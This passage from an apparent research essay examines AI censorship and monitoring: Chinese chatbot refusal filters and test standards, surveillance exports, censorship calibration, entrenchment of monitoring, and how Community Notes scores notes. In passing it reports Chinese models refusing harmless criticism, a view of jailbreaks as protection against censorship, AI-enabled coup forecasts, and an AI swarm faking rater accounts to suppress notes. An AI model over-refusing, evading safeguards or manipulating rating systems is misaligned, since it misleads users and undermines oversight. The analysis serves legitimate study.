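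Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. All five companies are subject to the same national rules, so the law evidently leaves them a lot of discretion. But Doubao is not necessarily freer, because the researchers counted only blocks by separate filters, which are unnecessary when the model itself repeats the official position.

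The services filtered questions very consistently but answers erratically. Across the five services, the answer filters blocked 349 queries at least once, but only 29 of those on all five attempts. A model words its answer differently each time, so the same question can produce a forbidden phrase on one attempt but not another. When asked who leads China, Qwen correctly named Xi, then replaced its answer with a content warning, although the government is very unlikely to have wanted to hide that fact.

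Regulators also require developers to test their models. Under the 2025 standard, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. In 2024, a Fudan University laboratory and a standards institute released a related test set that classifies a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration as a violation of socialist values.

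The standard therefore sets loose limits on both kinds of error. If one question in a thousand were forbidden, a model that only just met both limits would refuse more than 50 harmless questions for every forbidden one, by the earlier base-rate calculation. The real ratio is probably much lower, because most everyday questions have nothing to do with sensitive subjects.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined what triggers refusals in ten models. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Research from the early 2010s found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who left a lot of harsh criticism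 online but removed posts that could bring people together.

But the models were less selective than the human censors, and also refused some plain criticism even though they could tell it apart from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers make their models refuse too much because they have more to fear from leaving forbidden content available than from refusing too much. The standard's 5% limit on needless refusals discourages this, but it would not protect criticism that the regulator classes as forbidden.

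### Monitoring systems for export

Leaked files show that Chinese companies sell some of this technology abroad. Law summarises an analysis by the research group InterSecLab of files from one exporter, Geedge Networks, whose customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Geedge's systems look for suspicious patterns in internet traffic and give users behavioural scores. Human analysts, whom the buyer has to find, then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. The systems mainly help a government block services and identify the people using them, which is very different from judging whether a post is true.

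GoLaxy runs influence operations as well as monitoring, like the operators of the Malaysian platform that Anthropic exposed. The German Marshall Fund, which published Ohlberg's report, says that internal company documents archived at Vanderbilt University reveal extensive AI-assisted influence operations aimed at Western social media.

Research for future exports is also under way. A state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing collects online material in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Ryan and colleagues quote its plan for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". The laboratory justifies this by saying that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information to undermine ethnic unity. Its website describes plans, which are weaker evidence than a contract or a working system.

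### The authoritarian data problem

Repression may deprive a censor of the examples its software needs. A platform can train a classifier on the posts it deletes, but not on posts that people were too frightened to write. Suppose 1,000 residents are angry about their tap water. In a year of little repression, 400 of them complain online. After a wave of arrests, only 20 do, mostly indirectly. The classifier then has no examples of how the other 380 would write if they lost their fear.

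*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) showed how censored text can change a model. Yang and Roberts compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. One set came from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The other came from Baidu Baike, a domestic encyclopedia about 16 times larger, whose staff review every edit before publication. Both sets used the same training method.

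The researchers then measured whether a word such as "democracy" was closer to positive words, such as "stability", or to negative ones, such as "chaos". In simplified form, the score for a word *w* is

score(*w*) = average cos(*w*, positive words) − average cos(*w*, negative words),

where cos, the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, is higher for words with more similar uses. The two encyclopedias produced significantly different scores for democracy, freedom, collective action and historical events. The researchers also used each set of embeddings to build a model that judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. The models learned from the same labelled headlines but gave significantly different verdicts on those about elections, protest or the Communist Party.

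Unlike that experiment, a later study by Yang tested censorship itself. Farrell (2023) describes it in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang's own summary, reports that the AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government would most need it to be accurate.

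Farrell reports that adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly because they contained the blunt language that people avoided on Weibo. Law is more doubtful about foreign data. He writes that political talk inside China is often very different from talk on Western platforms, and that in simulations, extra data has not made up for the bias. Both accounts could be right if foreign posts reduce the bias without removing it. Farrell accepts that these posts are an imperfect substitute for what people in China would say without censorship.

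This problem helps dissidents only to a limited extent. If fear keeps 380 of the 400 complainers silent, the government has already prevented most of the criticism without a good classifier. The government runs into difficulty later, when it wants to know how angry people in the town are, or when something makes many of them speak at once.

### The calibration dilemma

Even with good data, a government has to choose a threshold for treating someone as a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the government sets the threshold low, it catches more real opponents but also punishes harmless people, who may turn against it, and if it raises the threshold to spare them, it misses threats.

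The threshold formula given earlier shows why the choice is unstable. If missing a call to protest would harm the government nine times as much as a wrongful removal, it should remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being such a call. But if loyal citizens become so angry at repeatedly losing posts about hospital queues that another wrongful removal would do as much harm as a missed call, the threshold should jump to 50%. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China swings between tightening and sudden loosening in this way, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials overreact because their superiors judge them on stability, and Beijing steps in when the backlash grows.

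Their main example is the end of China's "zero-COVID" policy. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict controls, protests broke out across the country. People held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without containing any forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

The protests show that one of the world's most elaborate censorship systems failed to stop people in many cities from acting together. They are weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the lockdowns were a health policy and officials relaxed that policy, not the setting of a classifier. The economy was also suffering, and the virus was spreading despite the controls. The party stayed in power, and police later tracked down and detained some of the protesters.

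A government can also ease the dilemma by demoting posts instead of removing them, because authors who do not notice have no reason to be angry. Ryan and colleagues report that Chinese platforms rank politically risky content lower in search results and comment threads while promoting official messages. Demotion lets a platform use a lower threshold for flagging posts with less risk of a backlash.

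People may also censor themselves because they overestimate the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* quotes one of the researchers as saying that AI's real power for authoritarian leaders often lies in "the perception that the system sees everything". An inaccurate system can therefore silence people, but it then has even less data to learn from.

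### Do stronger language models change the picture?

Much of the evidence for the data problem comes from classifiers trained on large numbers of labelled posts, but a language model needs far fewer. China Media Project pasted the leaked prompt and an article into ordinary Chinese chatbots, and the prompt worked without any special training. Large models are also trained on a great deal of text from outside China, so they may already have some of the benefit that Yang got by adding Twitter posts. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state control.

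Chinese systems already recognise established allusions. Four of the five chatbots that Ablove and colleagues tested blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a well-known reference to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989. Baidu's Ernie Bot ended a conversation when a user asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi. Models can also interpret pictures. When Ryan and colleagues showed several models photographs of protests and other sensitive subjects, Chinese models often refused to describe the photographs or left out the political details. In many cases, the models' written reasoning mentioned caution or content guidelines.

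Those allusions were old, though, and somebody had already noticed them. New ones are harder to detect. In November 2022 a blank sheet of paper meant something only because of where people held it and what had just happened. A current model with access to the news might detect that meaning from a few hundred posts, and an operator could then add a sentence about it to the prompt within minutes. Language models therefore probably shorten the time a new form of protest goes unnoticed, but even a few hours may be enough for a crowd to gather.

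Yang remains sceptical, arguing with a co-author in an article from the University of California, San Diego, that changing the algorithms, computing power or amount of data will not solve the problem. Language models share some of this problem because they also learn from censored text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, Amed and Knockel (2025) warn that models trained on such text are more likely to agree with the state. A propaganda department may want that, but a model used for censorship has to know the forbidden history well enough to recognise a hint about it. China's standard makes this harder by directing developers to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or undesirable. A company could avoid this conflict by keeping a less filtered model for its censors, since the rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public.

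In a rare test of a commercial product, Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, ran several real datasets through an automated censorship system from a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and they concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. This helps to explain why the leaked dataset matters even if nobody used it to delete anything. A system that often misjudges single posts may still identify which subjects and people to examine more closely.

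Stronger models probably ease the data problem more than the calibration dilemma. They miss fewer banned posts and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, but censors must still choose which kind of mistake to tolerate more. But if a better model wrongly flags one harmless post in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the backlash may be too small to worry the Chinese government. Testing current language models against older classifiers on posts from a crisis absent from the training data of both would settle the matter. Chinese companies could run that test, but they have little reason to publish the result.

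### Human reviewers and the cost of censorship

Before language models arrived, automation had not replaced China's human censors. Gary King and his colleagues reported in 2013 that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors. By 2019 ByteDance had more than 3,000 in one city, according to a Chinese report cited in ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*. The Open Technology Fund counted more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements between 2015 and 2022, and found no evidence that technical breakthroughs had significantly affected hiring. Its figures end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they provide little evidence about the effect of language models.

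Companies were still recruiting human reviewers in 2025. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from that year, and in many of them the companies asked for "political acumen" or a sense of what might become news. Baidu's system sends satire and coded speech to human reviewers, whose decisions are then used to train the model. The reviewers are therefore helping to automate their own work, and Ryan and colleagues expect fewer of them to be needed.

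The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At that rate, 1,000 reviewers cost $5 million to $10 million a year in wages. That is little for a company the size of ByteDance, and far less than it would lose if the authorities shut it down. Companies may therefore keep people for difficult cases long after a model could do most of the work more cheaply.

It is also unclear whether AI has saved the state any money. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That sum covers public security in general, so even a large saving on censorship might not show up in it.

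## Can control of monitoring help those in power to stay there?

The Chinese Communist Party held power for decades before language models existed, so its survival alone is poor evidence that AI monitoring keeps governments in office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses AI and power in general, argues that concentrated control does not by itself make anyone's power permanent, so a convincing argument for permanence must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

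The argument that monitoring entrenches rulers relies on a chain of events. Suppose the council with the unsafe tap water also controls the monitoring. Because monitoring costs little, the council can read every post about the water. It needs few staff, so hardly anyone could refuse an order or tell a reporter. Residents can't see how many of their neighbours are angry, so they don't organise. When somebody publishes the test results, the system removes them as false. The system stays in place long after the health scare that justified it. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

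### Cheap monitoring and fewer people who might refuse

The fall in the cost of monitoring is well established. ICE's cheap access to Zignal's software is one example, and other governments have used similar tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) summarises reports that Russia's Oculus project automatically detects forbidden text and monitors people who share it, and that Iranian agencies have used software to estimate public attitudes. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media.

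It is harder to show that fewer people remain who might refuse. Suppose each person working on a monitoring system has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking evidence of abuse in a given year. A leak that year would be almost certain with the 22,000 reviewers in the earlier example, but the chance would be about 5% with a language model and 50 engineers.

Changes in Chinese police hiring fit this argument. Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023; not the study of the same title by Cao, Li and Yue) found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. This shows software replacing some police work, but it doesn't show that any of the officers departments didn't hire would have disobeyed.

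Keeping people in the process may achieve little if they approve whatever the software suggests. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in the US, the UK, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. One was Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The military said analysts checked its suggestions against international law, but investigative reports found that some spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male.

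Some researchers expect AI to let people seize power with very few supporters. Tom Davidson and his colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, so this part of the argument is a forecast. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of coups. It also points out that AI makes a ruler more capable but more dependent on whoever supplies and runs the AI. For example, a president who uses AI in place of 22,000 reviewers may come to depend on a single company.

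The head of one such company recognises part of this danger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and listed AI companies among the risks.

A model could in principle refuse to help those in power stay there, as a person might. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But this safeguard would fail if the company rewrote the document and retrained the model, or if a government switched to a supplier whose model would comply.

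### How hiding a few posts could stop a protest

People who want to protest may go only if they expect a crowd. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 adults want to march over the town's water, but each will go only if she expects at least 500 people, because the police could easily arrest a smaller group. Sixty of the 600, or one in ten, post online that they are willing to march. Residents know that about one in ten speaks up, so they multiply the number of posts they see by ten to estimate how many would march.

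If the 60% of the town who want to march can see all 60 posts, they expect 600 people and they march. If the council hides 12 of the posts, a fifth of the total, these people see 48, expect 480 people and stay at home.

In general, if *W* people are willing to march, each needs to expect at least *T* people, and the monitor hides a share *h* of the posts, residents expect *W*(1 − *h*) people. The march fails when

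*h* > 1 − *T*/*W*.

In this example, the council would have to hide more than 1 − 500/600, or about 17%, of the posts. If each resident needed to expect only 300 people at the protest, the council would have to hide more than half. Modest censorship can therefore stop a protest that has only just enough support, but it has much less effect on one that has much more support than it needs.

The example also depends on residents not knowing how much the council hides. If they knew it was 20%, they could divide 48 by 0.8 to work out that there were 60 posts. This gives a ruler another reason to demote posts quietly instead of removing them openly. A reputation for hiding everything could backfire, because residents might assume that many more people agreed with them than did.

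Voters need less coordination than protesters. A resident can vote against the council in secret even if she thinks no one else will. She may still need to know what others think to judge which opposition candidate has a chance, and a new party needs to find its supporters before it can put up candidates.

Research on real protests gives mixed support to this link. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied VK, Russia's main social network, during the protests of 2011. They estimated that a 10% increase in VK's reach in a city raised the number of protesters by 19%, probably by making protests easier to organise rather than by spreading criticism of the government.

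An experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite of what the tap-water example predicts. Before the annual march of 1 July 2016, researchers told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought they weren't needed. The march was legal and took place every year, so a small crowd was in less danger than in the example.

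Neither study tested AI monitoring. A hidden filter could plausibly stop people from acting together, and China's human censors seem to have believed this, since they concentrated on posts that could bring people together. But nobody has shown how often such filtering works.

### Did surveillance AI reduce unrest in China?

Beraja and his colleagues provide the best measurements of whether AI helps a government keep control. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for those in which police and other security agencies bought facial recognition.

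Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. About 18 extra events of unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) in one quarter led to roughly 0.7 extra facial recognition contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. They also bought more surveillance cameras.

Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so the best-equipped places may have the most protests even if the technology prevents some. Because comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it worked, the researchers used the weather. Certain local conditions, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China, helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest. The researchers then tested if weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more AI.

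A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and cameras reduced it by at least half. AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which suggests that well-run local government does not explain the result.

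The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The counts also rely on news reports, so if the same police forces became better at keeping protests out of the news, the results would exaggerate the technology's effect. The results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes such exaggeration less likely.

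These results show that AI can help a government suppress unrest, but they do not show that it keeps the government in office. The researchers do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition also works differently from a system that reads posts. It helps police identify people who are already in the street, while a system that reads posts might stop people from finding one another before they get there.

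The purchases also helped the industry grow. Within two years of winning a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools to control its own population can therefore make those tools better and more widely available abroad.

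Surveillance that identifies likely opponents may reduce how much rulers need to spend on keeping the public content, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021). If so, some people could lose public services even if they never post anything the monitor would flag.

### When evidence of abuse counts as misinformation

A monitor can suppress evidence against its own government even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a resident publishes a leaked copy of official water tests that only the council holds. A fact-checker asks the council whether the results are real, and the council says they are not. If the fact-checker treats the council as the authority on its water, it will rate the leak false, even if it is usually honest and accurate.

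Police in Wuhan did something similar when they reprimanded Li Wenliang for his warning about COVID-19. In 2023 India's central government introduced a rule under which an official unit would identify false or misleading claims about the government's own business. Platforms that left those claims up would have risked losing their safe harbour from liability for users' posts. The Supreme Court suspended the unit in March 2024, a day after the government formally established it, and the Bombay High Court struck down the rule that September.

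Both cases show that officials can use a ban on falsehoods to protect themselves, or create the power to do so, but neither shows that suppressing evidence this way has kept an elected government in office.

### Who decides what an assistant withholds?

If a resident asks a chatbot about the water instead of searching for posts, she may never see the leaked tests. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and finding information was the most common use. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026) cite this survey in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, where they argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit".

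Their argument concerns alignment, the methods developers use to make a model behave as they intend. These methods work whatever the intention is. A technique that stops an assistant from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre or a water test. Whoever sets the rules therefore decides what the assistant withholds, and better methods will also enforce bad rules more reliably.

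Developers can intervene at three stages. Before training, they filter the text the model learns from. After initial training, they adjust how it answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers can also give a model written principles, which are easier to change than a large set of human judgements. Once the model is in use, they can control it with hidden instructions or a separate filter on its answers.

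| Stage | How a censor could hide the water tests | Cost and depth | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Delete every document that mentions the results | Very expensive; the model never learns the facts | Chinese companies filter out text containing politically sensitive keywords |
| Post-training | Reward answers that repeat the council's denial | Moderate to high cost; lasting, but users can sometimes get round it | China's regulator requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that models must refuse, about half on ideology and criticism of the party |
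| Run-time control | Add a hidden instruction to avoid the subject, or block answers about it | Cheap and quick; does not change what the model knows | Grok's answers changed after Elon Musk objected to some of them, apparently because of new hidden instructions |

Data filtering can affect models outside the country that orders it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which even Western models left out sensitive facts when questioned in simplified Chinese, probably because their training data included censored text. Run-time control is easier to change but can go badly wrong. Some of Grok's new instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

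One objection is that researchers should stop working on alignment altogether, because adults should be free to ask for any information they want. On this view, "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) protect people from censorship, much as VPNs do. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards can help criminals and have already been linked to suicides. More autonomous systems could do greater damage.

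A government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China does, so others think the danger is exaggerated. But people know when a service is banned, while a resident who asks about her water and gets a polite but incomplete answer has no reason to look elsewhere.

Ball and Hackemann accept that courts and laws in liberal democracies offer some protection if officials are willing and technically able to enforce them. In the US, the constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models, but it might protect a company that slanted its own. The examples in their paper show that governments and owners already use these methods to shape answers. It is unknown whether this has helped any of them stay in power.

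### Entrenchment without a tyrant

A monitoring system can become hard to remove even if nobody wants to abuse it. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied, only one was formally dismantled. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four are expanding. A security crisis preceded at least three of the six. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later work, so their sample can't show how often such systems survive.

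Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, its tool for detecting welfare fraud, after a series of audits. During testing, the tool was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. Outside researchers also evaluated the facial recognition vans used by British police and found that officers had wide discretion over how to use them, but use of the vans is still spreading. One likely reason for the difference is that Amsterdam stopped its system at the pilot stage, before many people depended on it.

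Contracts are one reason monitoring can continue after a change of government. ICE's five-year deal with Zignal began in 2025 and runs past the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029. It will stay in place by default unless a new president cancels it. Britain's monitoring team, under a new name and remit, outlasted both the pandemic and the change of governing party in 2024.

Authorities can use stored data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Moscow introduced its facial recognition payment system, Sfera, as a convenience for metro passengers. According to reports cited by Sania and colleagues, by 2022 police had detained 141people identified through Sfera for taking part in protests. Police also pre-emptively arrested past protesters before major holidays. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data restricts how organisations handle it but exempts law enforcement and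 national security.

Staff and software shape what a new minister can do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who still sign decisions while the technical system determines which options are practical. Suppose a new minister wants her department to stop tracking "distrust in government". If every report, staff target and warning uses that category, she can order the change on her first day and still receive the old analysis a year later. She also has a personal reason to keep the system. If she closes it and a riot follows, people will blame her, but few will notice if it keeps burying true posts.

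Police can keep enforcing restrictions on speech after a court strikes them down. In 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down a law that made "grossly offensive" online messages a crime. Police were still opening cases under it years later, and in 2022 the court ordered them to stop.

Dividing control of a monitoring system does not necessarily make it easier to remove. Flock Safety, an American company, supplies cameras that read number plates to police, businesses and residents' associations in thousands of cities. Sania and colleagues found that this network was hard to regulate because responsibility was divided among so many users. If a town cancels its contract and removes its cameras, its residents will still pass cameras in the next town.

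Rules that restrain officials can persist as well. The consent decree of March 2026 will bind three American agencies for ten years, whoever is president. Whatever is already in place therefore tends to stay, including safeguards if legislators create them early enough.

### What can loosen a ruler's hold

Censorship deprives rulers of information they need. Karpa and colleagues explain that if the leaders of a large authoritarian state silence independent sources, they have to rely on local officials and the security services, who can use this dependence to promote their own interests. For example, a mayor whose town's water is poisoning people will not tell the capital. AI can summarise millions of posts for the leadership, but those posts will leave out the complaints that people were too frightened to write.

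Visible repression can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. When Saudi Arabia's arrests of online activists became public, Google searches for their names rose and their followers became more hostile to the government. The activists criticised the government less after their release, so the arrests partly achieved their purpose. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, some users turned to VPNs, which also gave them access to other blocked sites.

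Elections have removed governments that spied on their opponents. In 2019 Polish security services used spyware against Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign. The governing party won that year but lost power in 2023. This was targeted hacking, not mass monitoring of posts, but it gave officials more intimate information about their rivals than public posts would have.

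An election may end the monitoring that the winners consider hostile while leaving them free to expand the kind they find useful. The Trump administration closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation within three months of taking office, but ICE bought Zignal's monitoring software later the same year.

Experts disagree about how confident to be that democracies can correct course. The pro-democracy group Freedom House wrote that most democracies had shown themselves "responsive and capable of course correction". *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as hard to reconcile with recent coups in West Africa and democratic decline elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that the average level of liberal democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1985.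 That decline has many causes, and the figures do not isolate the effect of monitoring.

Rival platforms give people somewhere else to publish, but they can also divide a movement's supporters. Enikolopov and his colleagues found fewer protests in Russian cities where users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook. In the tap-water example, if the 60 posts were split equally among three sites and each resident used only one, she would see 20 posts and might expect only 200 people to march. The march could then fail without any censorship. But the council would have to hide posts on three sites, and a local reporter who checked all of them could publish the total.

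## Can false claims be countered without a central judge?

A platform can leave a doubtful post up and let other users attach a correction. Twitter began testing such a system, called Birdwatch, in January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. A note appears beneath a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so majority support is not enough.

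A mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken removal. If the tap-water post is true and a wrong note appears beneath it, readers can still see the post, check the note's source and decide for themselves. But a false post also stays up, with no correction until enough volunteers agree on one.

### How the scoring works

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then looks for the numbers that best explain everyone's ratings of every note. *Birdwatch* (2022) set out the model, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

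*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ).

The predicted rating is the sum of the overall mean, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. X shows a note if its helpfulness, *i*ₙ, reaches 0.40 and its viewpoint, *f*ₙ, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further checks.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that a viewpoint is a position on a line with a neutral midpoint at zero. The software infers these positions from past ratings of notes, without data on anyone's politics. On X, they roughly match left and right. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive, so the model predicts a high rating and gives the note little credit for getting one.

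Suppose 80 council supporters and 20 opponents rate two notes on the tap-water post. One note calls the author a liar who wants to wreck the council. The other links to the water company's latest test results and explains which dates they cover. To keep the sums simple, supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1, everyone is equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and the overall mean is 0.2.

| | Partisan note | Sourced note |
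|---|---|---|
| Supporters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Opponents who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall support | 80% | 70% |
| Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome | Stays hidden | Appears |

Supporters give the partisan note an average rating of 1 and opponents give it 0, so 1 = 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ and 0 = 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ. Solving these equations gives a helpfulness (*i*ₙ) of only 0.3. The sourced note averages 0.7 on both sides. Viewpoint cannot explain equal support from both sides, so the model attributes that support to helpfulness.

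The real system also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has *k* ratings, and *r̄* is the average amount by which they exceed what the other terms predict, then

*i*ₙ ≈ *r̄* × *k* / (*k* + 9).

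With *r̄* = 0.5, the sourced note passes comfortably with 100 ratings but fails with 30. This prevents a few friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated.

The score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a false note could appear beneath a true post if both sides wrongly believe the council's denial.

### How much notes reduce the spread of false claims

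Notes work well once they appear, but by then most of the audience has often already seen the post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received notes. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1% and views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, including the time before the note, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%.

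How much a note reduced reposts depended mostly on how quickly it appeared. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours of a post cut its total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%.

Even if notes reduce the spread of individual posts, they may have little effect across a platform. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same team. In one, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%. In the other, the team found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right if few misleading posts get notes, or if the notes appear late.

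A note can also lead an author to delete a post. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, cite research in which notes increased the odds of deletion by 103%. If an author had a 5% chance of deleting a post anyway, a note would raise that to just under 10%. However, being corrected does not seem to change authors' habits, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

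The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Scientists had studied the vaccines closely by then, so volunteers had good sources to link to. Volunteers who write a note about a new rumour may have only the council's statement to link to.

### Why most notes never appear

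About 9% of notes on X are shown, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Many of the others should stay hidden. But the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a study in which users never saw an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had proposed one. During the UK riots of summer 2024, notes were largely invisible to users, according to research by the think tank Demos described in VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

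A note can also lose its helpful status and disappear after X has displayed it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that this happened to 30.2% of displayed notes. Many more people rated a note once it became visible. Those who shared its author's viewpoint tended to support it, while those with opposing views increasingly voted it down. Notes about health or politics, and notes on influential people's posts, were the most likely to disappear.

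These weaknesses matter most in elections. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it checked with false claims about the 2026 US midterms had no note (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026). *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, law enforcement officials and the Associated Press disputed it. Both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed the rating process.

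Requiring support from both sides gives each side a near-veto. In the tap-water example, suppose nine more opponents rate the sourced note "not helpful". Support among opponents falls from 14 of 20 to 14 of 29, and the note's helpfulness score drops from 0.5 to 0.39. The note then disappears, even though 64% of all raters still find it helpful. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

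Getting a false note published is harder, because the organisers need convincing accounts on both sides. But they could build up these accounts by rating ordinary notes for months, and an AI swarm could do that for little money.

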